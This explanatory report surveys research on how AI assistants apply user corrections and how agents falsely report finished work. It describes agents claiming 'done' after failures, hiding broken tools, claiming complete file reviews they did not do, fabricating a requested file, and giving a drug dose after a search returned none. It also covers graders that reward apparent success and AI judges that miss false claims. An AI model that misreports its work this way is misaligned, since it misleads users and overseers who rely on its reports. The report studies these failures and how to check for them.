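Choi and colleagues propose that the user edit the assistant's text directly instead of describing the change in a new message. The user corrects the mistake, deletes whatever depends on it, and lets the model continue from there. In the price quote, the user would replace 15 with 12, delete the discount amount, net price, tax and total, and have the assistant write them again. The old figures would then no longer be in the text the model works from.

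To test this at scale, Choi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, write the feedback and make the edits instead of human experts. They compared in-place editing with ordinary feedback messages and with a mixture of the two, in which the model received the edited text in a new message but could still see the whole conversation. The table gives two of their results as the cumulative share of problems solved.

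| | Before feedback | After nine rounds of messages | After nine rounds of edited text sent as messages | After nine rounds of in-place edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Competition maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |

In the science test, nearly all of the advantage came from putting the correction in the right place. In the maths test, placement alone made no difference, and the advantage came from removing the old text. In a check that used Gemma, the editing model made an appropriate edit on the maths problems only about 40 per cent of the time, so a careful person might get better results.

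Fifteen researchers also tried the methods on summaries of papers they knew well. They rated in-place editing above feedback messages on every measure, and the biggest difference was in how tiring they found the work. Some complained that the model responded to messages by changing parts they had not mentioned and undoing edits they had already accepted. They rated a combination of the two methods highest, and several described using messages to reorganise the text and in-place edits to polish it.

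Editing the assistant's reply in place works only if the user knows the right answer and can find everything that depends on the mistake. A user could easily delete a wrong total but forget the covering email that repeats it. In-place editing also helps less with work outside the chat, because changing the reply does not change a record in a sales system. Choi and colleagues tested only open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, partly because most commercial providers do not let users make a model continue from edited text.

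### Patching and rebuilding

An assistant can apply a correction by patching the existing work or by rebuilding it from the corrected requirements. Patching is quicker and keeps the parts that were right, but it also keeps any residue the assistant misses. To test whether an instruction to rebuild would help, Lin and colleagues told the model, after the clarification, to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent, and the average residue score fell from 0.100 to zero.

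The test was very small. There were only 200 trials across all such remedies, and the success rates are consistent with 7 and 11 successes out of 40. If those were the counts, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The fall in residue could also reflect a change in four or fewer answers. Even with the instruction to rebuild, nearly three-quarters of the answers failed. Lin and colleagues present the result as a check on their explanation and don't claim the instruction is a general solution.

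They also tried to prevent the problem by changing when the model committed to an interpretation. Models that answered immediately chose a wrong interpretation 40 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent for those that first listed their assumptions. Models that asked a question first never did, but their answers still contained some residue. Only a two-phase routine, in which the model resolved the ambiguity and then wrote the answer afresh, eliminated both the wrong interpretations and the residue. The percentages suggest that each method was tested on only about ten dialogues.

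Keeping notes did not reliably help. When the models had a summary of the conversation instead of the full history, their success rate rose from 43.2 to 48.7 per cent, but their average residue score also rose, from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate check, 62.5 per cent of summaries presented an unresolved point as settled. A running record of the task's current state raised the residue score further, to 0.295. A note such as "existing customers: 15 per cent" does not show whether the user gave the figure or the assistant guessed it.

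Notes worked better when they contained only the requirements still in force. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that updates a list of these requirements after every message and removes conclusions that depended on a deleted requirement. It raised one model's average score from 0.367 to 0.467, although simpler recaps with the same computing budget did not do significantly worse. Some failures happen even when the model has the right instructions. A perfectly accurate list raised the score to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 that the model achieved when it received the final request without the old conversation. Tack and colleagues saw the same pattern when they restated the full, correct request to GPT 5.5 at every turn. On database questions with changes of task, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent but did not reach the 80 per cent it achieved with a single message.

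These results favour starting a new conversation with one complete, corrected request, but a restart loses anything the user forgets to include. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, measured the effect of this loss in guessing games, in which a model asks questions to identify what the user has in mind. After a wrong guess, a model that restarted with almost no information needed 42 more exchanges on average. It needed 12 when separate software picked out the inferences most likely to be wrong and checked them with the user, and 8 when the software could also drop the most doubtful ones without asking. The model was worse than the software at finding its own mistakes, and letting the software choose what to check led to 41 per cent fewer extra exchanges than letting the model choose.

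Restarting took much less extra work when the missing information was easy to recover. In dialogues about bookings, where each requirement was a simple value such as a price range or an area, a restart took 3.2 extra exchanges and selective repair took 2.6. The discount is closer to this case, because the user can write down the whole request in a few lines: the goods, the price, the rule for each type of customer and the tax rate. For a long software project, nobody may have a complete list of what has been agreed, so selective repair is likely to be the better choice. Morosini and colleagues assume that the user's goal stays the same, so their method would not suit a user who had changed the discount policy itself.

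### Total failures with and without read-back

The earlier formula for misunderstandings that survive read-back, m × (1 − s × n), covers only whether the assistant understands the correction. Let u be that surviving share, and let q be the chance that the assistant fails to apply a correction it has understood. The chance that a correction fails for either reason is

u + (1 − u) × q.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant misunderstands 2 per cent of corrections, that read-back reveals 90 per cent of those misunderstandings, and that the user notices 60 per cent of the ones it reveals. Read-back then reduces u, the rate of uncaught misunderstandings, from 2 per cent to 0.92 per cent. If q, the rate at which correctly understood corrections still fail, is 14 per cent, total failure falls only from 15.7 to 14.8 per cent. Out of 1,000 corrections, read-back prevents about 9 failures and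 148 remain.

The 14 per cent value is close to the share of coding answers that Lin and colleagues did not count as revised, but it is not an estimate of q for current assistants. Some of those answers may have come from misunderstandings, and some of the revised answers were probably still wrong. Results for newer models range from almost no loss after one clear correction to very large losses after many changes, so the table varies both the clarity of the correction and the difficulty of applying it. All the values are illustrative, and read-back works equally well in each row.

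| Correction | Misunderstood without read-back | q | Total failure without read-back | Total failure with read-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, easy to apply | 2% | 4% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Clear, hard to apply | 2% | 14% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Ambiguous, easy to apply | 20% | 4% | 23.2% | 12.8% |
| Ambiguous, hard to apply | 20% | 14% | 31.2% | 21.9% |

Read-back helps most when the correction is ambiguous. For a clear correction that is hard to apply, even a perfect read-back would leave the total failure rate at 14 per cent. Halving q to 7 per cent would reduce that rate to 8.9 per cent, even without read-back.

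Even if an assistant rarely ignores corrections, q can be fairly high. Suppose a new discount affects five places in a set of documents, and the assistant has a 3 per cent chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent.

The calculation assumes that read-back has no effect on q. If restating a correction helps the model apply it, the benefit would be larger. The user may also miss the remaining failures, since an assistant can report a change it has not made.

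## False reports that a correction has been made

A reply such as "Done, the discount is now 12 per cent" is a false completion report if the quote still shows 15 per cent, whether or not the assistant meant to deceive. It is worse than an admitted failure because the user has no reason to check the quote before it goes to the customer.

### How often agents misreport their work

Published rates of false reports range from about 10 per cent to more than 75 per cent, mostly because researchers calculate them from different sets of cases. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of reports from real programming sessions, whether or not the work had gone well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered only episodes in which a developer objected to something, and *Babysitting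 AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covered only failures that users described on Reddit. The other two studies used test tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined tasks that agents had failed, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined file reviews that agents had left incomplete.

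| Source | What the researchers divided by | Share with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports on coding work | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 6,623 failures described by users | 10.3% |
| Advani, customer service | 1,730 failed conversations | 35.6% |
| Advani, personal apps | 1,879 failed tasks with an explicit status | 75.8% |
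| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | 52.8% |

The first row is the closest estimate of the chance that a user who opens a report will find something wrong in it. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the session, and another verified the result. They counted claims that went beyond the evidence as well as claims that contradicted it, so a miscounted list of files counts the same as a false "Done". They did not count claims they could not settle, so the figure may be too low. Of the 162 affected reports, 100 contained more than one such claim.

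The 75.8 per cent figure comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in apps such as email, payments and shopping, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. Advani measured how often agents wrote "success" after failing, not how often a report of "success" was false. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded two agent designs that always reported success when they finished, and 3,120 runs that ended without any status.

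The customer-service tests used newer models. In a typical false report, an agent told a customer that it had changed a booking and refunded $686 when the database contained no such change. There were 616 such reports, which made up 36 per cent of the failures but only 6 per cent of all conversations, because the agents succeeded in 8,146 others. The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

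Between February 2025 and April 2026, the developers objected less often, but a growing share of their objections were to false or premature reports. Tang and colleagues did not find a statistically significant rise in that share when they looked at code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Part of the growth may therefore reflect a shift towards command-line agents, where such reports were already more common.

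None of the six figures is specific to corrections, so they give only a rough idea of how often "I've updated that" will be false.

### Claims of complete work, by model

When a correction affects many files, an AI assistant may report on them all at once, for example by saying "I've changed the rate in all the documents". Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who found that an agent had not really updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had.

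Smyth and colleagues tested claims of this kind with five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. They asked each agent how it had scoped its review, then compared the answer with the record of what it had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. All the files fitted within the models' length limits.

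| Model | Left at least one file unopened | Of those runs, claimed a complete review | Of those runs, did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |
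| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which refused three of the tasks and had 40. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the files it hadn't opened, which could mislead a user almost as easily. Across all models, agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if every agent that opened all the files had said so, fewer than half of the claims of complete review would have been true.

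Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened everything. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more (77 per cent), but their users at least knew about the gap.

These rates would probably be lower for a short correction. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be long and demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. While developing the tasks, they tested them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models.

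### What agents misreport and what it costs

Yang and colleagues also classified a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3 per cent of them, misdescribed what it saw or did in 13.3 per cent, given a faulty technical explanation in 12.4 per cent, and credited real work or information to the wrong file, version or source in 8.3 per cent. A few claims fell into more than one category. The set includes only problems that users noticed and agents conceded, so the proportions may differ among the 37 per cent of ordinary reports with a false or unsupported claim.

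In most of the overstated successes, the agent had done real work. The most common type, with 110 claims, was a report that something was complete when a required part was missing. For example, an agent might say it has applied a new discount when it has updated the draft quote but not the covering email. In another 71 claims, the agent said that something worked when it failed under some condition. It might say that the pricing spreadsheet follows the new rule when it does so only for new customers.

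A report can be false even when much of the work before it succeeded. In one case, an agent was working on a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a software project's maintainers can review and accept. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the contributor's own copy, which was where the pull request took its contents from.

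The user challenged the report because the pull request's page still showed conflicts. The agent looked up which version the page was tracking and tried uploading again under the expected name, but nothing changed. It then found that it had been using the wrong copy of the project, so it connected to the right one and uploaded the work there. A last check showed that the pull request contained the new version and had no conflicts. The tests had been accurate, but they could not show where the work had been uploaded.

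In the cases that Yang and colleagues could trace, resolving a false or unsupported claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three), and about one case in ten took nine or more. The agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6), excluding the time users spent reading, thinking and typing between replies. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 per cent in other sessions, although some of the dissatisfaction may have been about the broken software rather than the claim.

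Agents seldom correct their own mistakes without prompting. They did so in only 3 per cent of the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, which included every kind of complaint. Users can't count on noticing the mistakes either. The 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice.

### Tasks that cannot succeed

If the sales system refuses to save the new discount, the only accurate report is that the change failed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, 2025) created similar situations with 200 tasks that an agent could not complete as asked. For example, they disabled the file-reading tool or asked for a document that did not exist.

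When the reading tool was broken, the 11 models answered without reporting the failure in 62.5 per cent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. When the file opened but did not contain the answer, the average was 76.4 per cent. When the agent could not open the right file but could open one with a similar name, it used the substitute without mentioning the failure in 53.6 per cent of cases.

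Some agents also fabricated evidence. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they wrote a file themselves and presented it as the download in 45 per cent of cases. A user who checked only that the file existed would have accepted it. Guo and colleagues did not count a fabricated file against the agent if it contained any hint that it was synthetic.

All the models in this test are now old, and the same model could do well on one task and badly on another. GPT-5, for example, reported the problem every time the document did not exist, but failed to report a broken reading tool in 62.5 per cent of cases.

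### Why agents report success after a failure

An agent may misread the state of the work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested whether agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings could judge their own progress, and found that their bias grew as a task went on. At the start, hardly any requirements have been met, so an agent that reports no progress is usually right. Later, it has to check whether its latest action worked and whether its earlier results still hold. The agents judged more accurately after the task was over, so checking the work at the end may be more reliable than tracking progress along the way.

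Yang and colleagues describe an agent that misread the output of a program that checks code for errors. The agent kept only the line stating that the program had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

Misreading may not be the whole explanation, because agents claim success after a failure more often than they report failure after a success. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated robot and said at the end whether they had succeeded. Three of the agent set-ups, one using GPT-6 Astra and two using Claude Opus 5, claimed success after 27 of their 99 failures but reported failure after 2 of their 126 successes. Part of this imbalance may arise because an almost finished task is easily mistaken for a finished one.

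Another explanation is that the agent treats an edit as proof of its effect. This describes 56 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plug-in and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plug-in would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. The session records show that the claims went further than the evidence, but not why the model generated them.

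Training may also reward false reports. Developers train agents partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader scores well. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for apparent success and 0 for an admitted failure or a false report that it catches. If it catches half of all false reports, they earn 0.5 points on average, while honest admissions earn none. To remove this advantage, the grader would have to deduct at least a point for each false report it caught, or give credit for admissions.

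*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives a failed run the same score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. Faulty graders could worsen this problem. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that automatically built training tasks sometimes include graders whose rewards do not match whether the agent met the requirements.

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This may be why GPT-5 did so well when the document did not exist. But the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48 per cent of the runs in which they had left files unopened, so any benefit did not extend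 to all kinds of work. Smyth and colleagues did not test the training explanation, and Tang and colleagues also offer it only as a possibility.

The user's instructions affect how often agents report failures. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat a short error message as a minor glitch and carry on, especially when told to produce a particular kind of answer. In tests on three models, dropping the requirement for a fixed answer format cut the rate of unreported failures from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for one model, from 95 to 72.5 for another and from 87.5 to 52.5 for the third. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything that went wrong also helped, but 25 to 50 per cent of failures still went unreported.

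False reports may also be rarer when the user can see the result. In Advani's telephone-support tests, the simulated customer could check the state of the device or account, and agents falsely reported success in 3 per cent of failures, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tests. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telephone support differs from the other two settings in more than this respect.

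A single inaccurate report can have more than one of these causes. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48 per cent of the inaccurate reports they found, because conversation logs often omit the state of the project.

### Error and deception

A false report does not by itself show that the agent had information to the contrary. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* calls a claim of success after a proven failure a "lie", but states that its test cannot establish whether the agent knew of the failure. Guo and colleagues count a report as deception if the task failed and the report made it look successful, whether or not the agent knew. In one case, though, their logs show that the agent did have contrary information. Its search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", and it then gave the user a specific dose.

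*DecepEval* (2026) sets a stricter test for deception. The truth must be verifiable, the agent must have received it, and the agent's answer must conflict with an important part of it in a way that could mislead the recipient in a later decision. The judge must also rule out ordinary error, tool failure and honest disclosure. If the sales system returns "record locked, change not saved" and the assistant replies "Done", that could count as deception, because the assistant had the error message. If the system wrongly returned "saved", the same reply would be an honest error.

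A model can receive information without using it. It could overlook an error message, just as it can acknowledge a correction and not apply it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) deals with this by testing the model's knowledge first. It sets up a customer-service agent whose employer would benefit from denying the customer something they are owed, and counts a false denial as a lie only if the model has already correctly identified what the customer is entitled to.

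Researchers can also ask the agent afterwards whether it believed its false claims when it made them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) treats the claims the agent admits it disbelieved as a minimum for deliberate deception, and the rest as a maximum for honest error. These bounds hold only if the admissions are accurate, and the admissions come from the same agent whose statements are in doubt.

How to prevent another false report depends on whether this one was an error or a deception, though the difference doesn't matter to the customer who receives the wrong quote. Clearer error messages and rechecking the record would help an agent that had misread the outcome, but would do little about one that had learned to hide failures it had detected.

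### What "done" is worth

The value of a completion report depends on how often the assistant gives the same report after a failure. Let a be the share of corrections that the assistant applies, t the chance that it says "done" when it has applied one, and f the chance that it says "done" when it has not. By Bayes' rule, once the user hears "done", the chance that the assistant applied the correction is

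a × t ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × f).

Suppose the assistant applies 86 per cent of corrections, and says "done" for 98 per cent of those it applies and 76 per cent of those it doesn't. Out of 1,000 corrections, it applies 860 and says "done" for about 843 of them. It fails to apply the other 140 and says "done" for about 106 of them. The user therefore hears "done" 949 times, and 89 per cent of those reports are true. Since 86 per cent of all corrections succeed, hearing "done" raises the probability that a correction was applied by only three percentage points.

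The user learns much more when this assistant does not say "done" than when it does. That happens about 51 times, and the correction has failed in 34 of those cases (two-thirds).

Suppose the user relies on an independent check of the quote instead of the report. The check passes 98 per cent of the applied corrections, as before, but wrongly passes only 10 per cent of the failures. If a correction passes, there is then a 98 per cent chance that the assistant applied it, and the number of hidden failures drops from 106 to 14.

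These inputs are illustrative. Similar values appear in studies, but the studies cover different models doing different work, so 89 per cent is not an estimate for any real assistant. The table shows how this figure changes with a and f when t stays at 98 per cent.

| Corrections applied | "Done" after 15% of failures | After 34% | After 76% | After 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 74% | 56% | 50% |
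| 86% | 98% | 95% | 89% | 86% |
| 96% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

In the last column, the assistant says "done" equally often whether it succeeds or fails, so "done" is no evidence that the correction was made. The values in the bottom row are all high, but mainly because the assistant rarely fails.

The robot tests by Lyu and colleagues provide all three inputs for the same agents. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts, and 54 of its 57 claims of success (95 per cent) were correct. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 49 per cent of attempts with one version of the surrounding software and 45 per cent with another, and 73 per cent of its claims of success were correct with each. A claim of success from any of these agents was much stronger evidence than "done" in the 86 per cent example, because they less often claimed success after failing.

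However, there were few failures. Astra claimed success after 3 of its 20 failures, which is consistent with a true rate from about 5 to 36 per cent. Many of Opus 5's failures ended at a time or tool limit before it could report an outcome. In the 50 failures where it did report one, it claimed success 24 times.

### Asking "are you sure?"

A user who doubts the report may ask the assistant whether it is sure. The answer helps only if an assistant that has already said "done" is more likely to say yes when the work is right than when it is wrong. If it always repeats its first answer, the chance that the work is right stays at 89 per cent. Even if the second answer were independent of the first and equally accurate, a yes would raise that chance only to 91 per cent. Full independence is unlikely because the same model is judging the same conversation and may misread it the same way again.

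Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. After an agent wrote a fix for a software problem, a second agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read the code but not change it.

| Model | Average estimate | Fixes that worked | How often a working fix scored above a failing one |
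|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column is the most relevant to a user who asks "are you sure?". It compares the reviewers' confidence in a randomly chosen working fix with their confidence in a randomly chosen failing one, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The reviewers were nearly as confident about bad fixes as about good ones, so their confidence was of very little use in judging whether a fix worked.

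Newer models also misjudge their own work, but not always in the same direction. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated its score in the mid-90s on several runs where the actual score was below 50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. A user would have to know whether a model tends to overrate or underrate its work to interpret its answer.

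Asking the assistant to look for faults may work somewhat better. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, one fix added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search but failed to correct the problem. The ordinary reviewer thought the fix looked reasonable and gave it an 85 per cent chance of working. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it a 25 per cent chance.

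The share of all failing fixes that reviewers rated at 70 per cent or higher fell from 72 per cent with ordinary review to 45 per cent with fault-finding. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad fixes alike, without getting better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude seemed to get better at this, though the differences were not statistically significant.

As with other feedback, a specific challenge is more useful than a general one. For the quote, "The total is still £2,040" would be a better reply than "Are you sure?", but the user can only write it after looking at the total.

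## Checking the result without relying on the assistant's word

An independent check tests the work itself, so its result does not depend on what the assistant says about it. For the discount, the simplest is to open the saved quote and read the total. The table lists five checks, roughly from strongest to weakest. Those near the top involve inspecting the quote or the pricing rule directly, while the last relies on a record of how the assistant produced them.

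| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the saved work | The quote as stored in the sales system | Its current values | Other records that nobody opens |
| Comparing versions | The quote before and after the correction | Every change | Files outside the comparison |
| A before-and-after test | A case with a known right answer, run on the old and new versions | A fail, then a pass | Cases that nobody wrote a test for |
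| A telling example | A new request that the old and new rules would price differently | A price | Errors in stored files |
| A second model | The assistant's report and the log of its actions | A list of doubtful claims | Anything the log does not show |

### The saved record and what changed in it

The user should open the quote in the sales system, because a copy that the assistant pastes into the chat could contain the same mistake as its report. The user should also check the saved version, because if the assistant typed 12 into the discount field but never pressed Save, the screen may show 12 until someone reloads the page. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate on-screen controls, counts a task as done only after the agent commits the change, for example by pressing Save or Apply. It also lists near misses that must not count as success. Applying the right discount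 to the wrong customer's quote would be a near miss here.

One correct field is not enough. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition that covers every expected effect of an action. A new invoice, for example, must exist in the database and also have the right number and amount. For the draft quote, the condition is

rate = 12% and discount = £240 and net price = £1,760 and tax = £352 and total = £2,112.

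Someone who knows the business has to write the condition that the check tests, since software can't work it out from the edit alone. Some systems take time to show a change, so a check that runs too early may wrongly report a failure.

A file can contain a fault that doesn't show on the screen. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a spreadsheet shows the same total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number. If the assistant typed 2,112 over the formula, the quote would look right today but be wrong the next time the order changed. The system described in the paper includes a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the saved files, not the agent's account of its work. In one task, the checker found that the calendar contained only 8 of the 14 events the agent should have imported, although the Downloads folder contained a complete copy.

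Programs that read saved data agree with people more often than AI judges do. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both with human assessments of the results of 120 computer tasks. Programs written to inspect each application's data reached the same verdict as people on 113 tasks, and an AI judge that used the agent's log and screenshots did so on 95. The judge could miss tiny on-screen errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because Wei and colleagues left out tasks that no program could reliably check.

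The user also has to open the right version. One of the coding agents that Yang and colleagues studied reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix. The health check was real, but it was run on the previous version, and the new one had not started yet. Likewise, the user has to check the quote the customer will receive, not a working copy.

A correct final record does not show that everything the assistant said earlier was true. Huang and colleagues describe two runs of a task in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the system refused. In one run the agent admitted the failure, and in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. In both runs the agent later obtained permission and delivered them, so the automatic checker gave both full marks. Anyone who acted on the false claim before the actual delivery would have been misled.

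Comparing the quote with a copy from before the correction shows what else the assistant changed. Here it should show six changes: the rate, the discount, the net price, the tax, the total and the percentage in the covering email. If the email is missing, the assistant did not update it, and if the delivery date appears, the assistant changed something it should not have. Many systems keep earlier versions automatically, but where they don't, the user has to save a copy before sending the correction. The comparison covers only the files the user includes, so it would not reveal an old rate in a separate price template.

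### Two customers and a search for the old rate

When a correction will apply to later quotes, the user needs to test the rule as well as the draft. The user can enter the same £2,000 order in the company's price template twice, once for a new customer and once for an existing one, and compare the totals to see which rule the template follows.

| Rule in the template | New customer | Existing customer |
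|---|---|---|
| 15% for everyone | £2,040 | £2,040 |
| 12% for everyone | £2,112 | £2,112 |
| 12% for new customers, 15% for existing ones | £2,112 | £2,040 |
| 15% for new customers, list price for existing ones | £2,040 | £2,400 |
| 12% for new customers, list price for existing ones (correct) | £2,112 | £2,400 |

One customer's total isn't enough to show which of the five rules was applied, because £2,112 for the new customer fits three of them and £2,400 for the existing customer fits two.

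The user should run the test on the old template first. If the new customer's total is £2,040 before the correction and £2,112 afterwards, the test can detect the fault and the fault has gone. A test that passes both times does not show that the correction did anything, but it can still be useful. If existing customers were already paying the list price, their test should pass before and after, and a failure afterwards would mean that the assistant had broken a correct rule.

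The test should also follow the route people will use. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. But the page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. A test of the default alone would have missed this failure, while a search from the page would have revealed it.

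When the assistant works out each price in the conversation, there is no template to test. The user can instead ask for something that would come out differently without the correction, such as a quote for £1,000 of goods for another new customer. The total should be £1,056, but at the old rate it would be £1,020. This is a better test than asking what the discount is, because the assistant could copy that figure from the user's message. However, a right answer in the chat does not show that any stored file is right.

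Finally, the user can search the quote, the email and the template for any remaining "15". The old rate may also appear as "fifteen", as 0.15, or as 0.85 in a formula that multiplies the price by the fraction left after the discount. The user can also search for the amounts calculated from it, which are £300, £1,700, £340 and £2,040. Some matches will be unrelated, such as a delivery on 15 March, and others should stay, such as the rate in a quote already sent. A search with no matches does not prove that the old rate is gone. A template that gives every customer "the standard discount" contains no number to find, but the test with an existing customer would reveal the error.

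### A second model that reads the log

An agent's log records the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results it received. On a long task, the log may be too long for the user to read, but a second model can compare it with the agent's report. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, called FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in the report, looks for evidence in the log, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and a reason. Its instructions draw on the types of false claim the researchers found earlier. For example, it checks whether a test result belongs to the file the report names.

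Researchers compared FaithDetector with a plain request to the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods used the same reports and logs from real programming sessions, which contained 2,356 claims that the researchers could settle. FaithDetector had a macro-F1 of 93.06 per cent and the plain request 80.42 per cent, a difference of about 13 points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.7 to 15.5).

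Macro-F1 is built from precision and recall. For unfaithful claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of all unfaithful claims that the checker flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

FaithDetector's precision on unfaithful claims was 90.93 per cent and its recall 86.98 per cent, which gives an F1 of 88.91 per cent. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.21 per cent, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two. Equal weighting matters because a checker that approved every claim would be right about 79 per cent of the time, since that share of the claims was faithful, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44 per cent.

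The published percentages imply the following counts.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

The plain request missed two in five unfaithful claims. One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this mismatch, which the plain request missed. But FaithDetector also flagged a claim that installing some software had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim, since a successful installation normally creates that file.

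These results apply only to claims that can be checked against the log, because Yang and colleagues left other claims out of the comparison. All the sessions came from public software projects, and the researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector's output. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list of error types, because the plain request also lacked a set answer format.

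Advani found AI judges much less reliable. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read records of customer-service conversations and estimated whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured how often each judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. No judge exceeded 65 per cent with any prompt, and providing the full task specification did not help.

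Confident closing language misled the judges, who tended to rate an agent that admitted failure as less successful than one that falsely announced a refund, although both had failed. In the personal-app tasks, where the agents wrote no closing message, the judges treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. Advani tried telling the judges that an agent that only reads data cannot complete a task that requires a change. With that instruction, GPT-4o improved from 39 to 54 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 37 to 27 per cent.

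A simple statistical classifier that used only the sequence of actions reached 95 per cent on the same kind of records. In false successes, the agent typically read a lot of data, then declared the task complete without changing anything. For the discount, a log with no request to save the quote would be a similar warning sign. But this test compared false successes with failures the agent had reported. A user who hears "done" needs to tell false successes from real ones, which may be harder.

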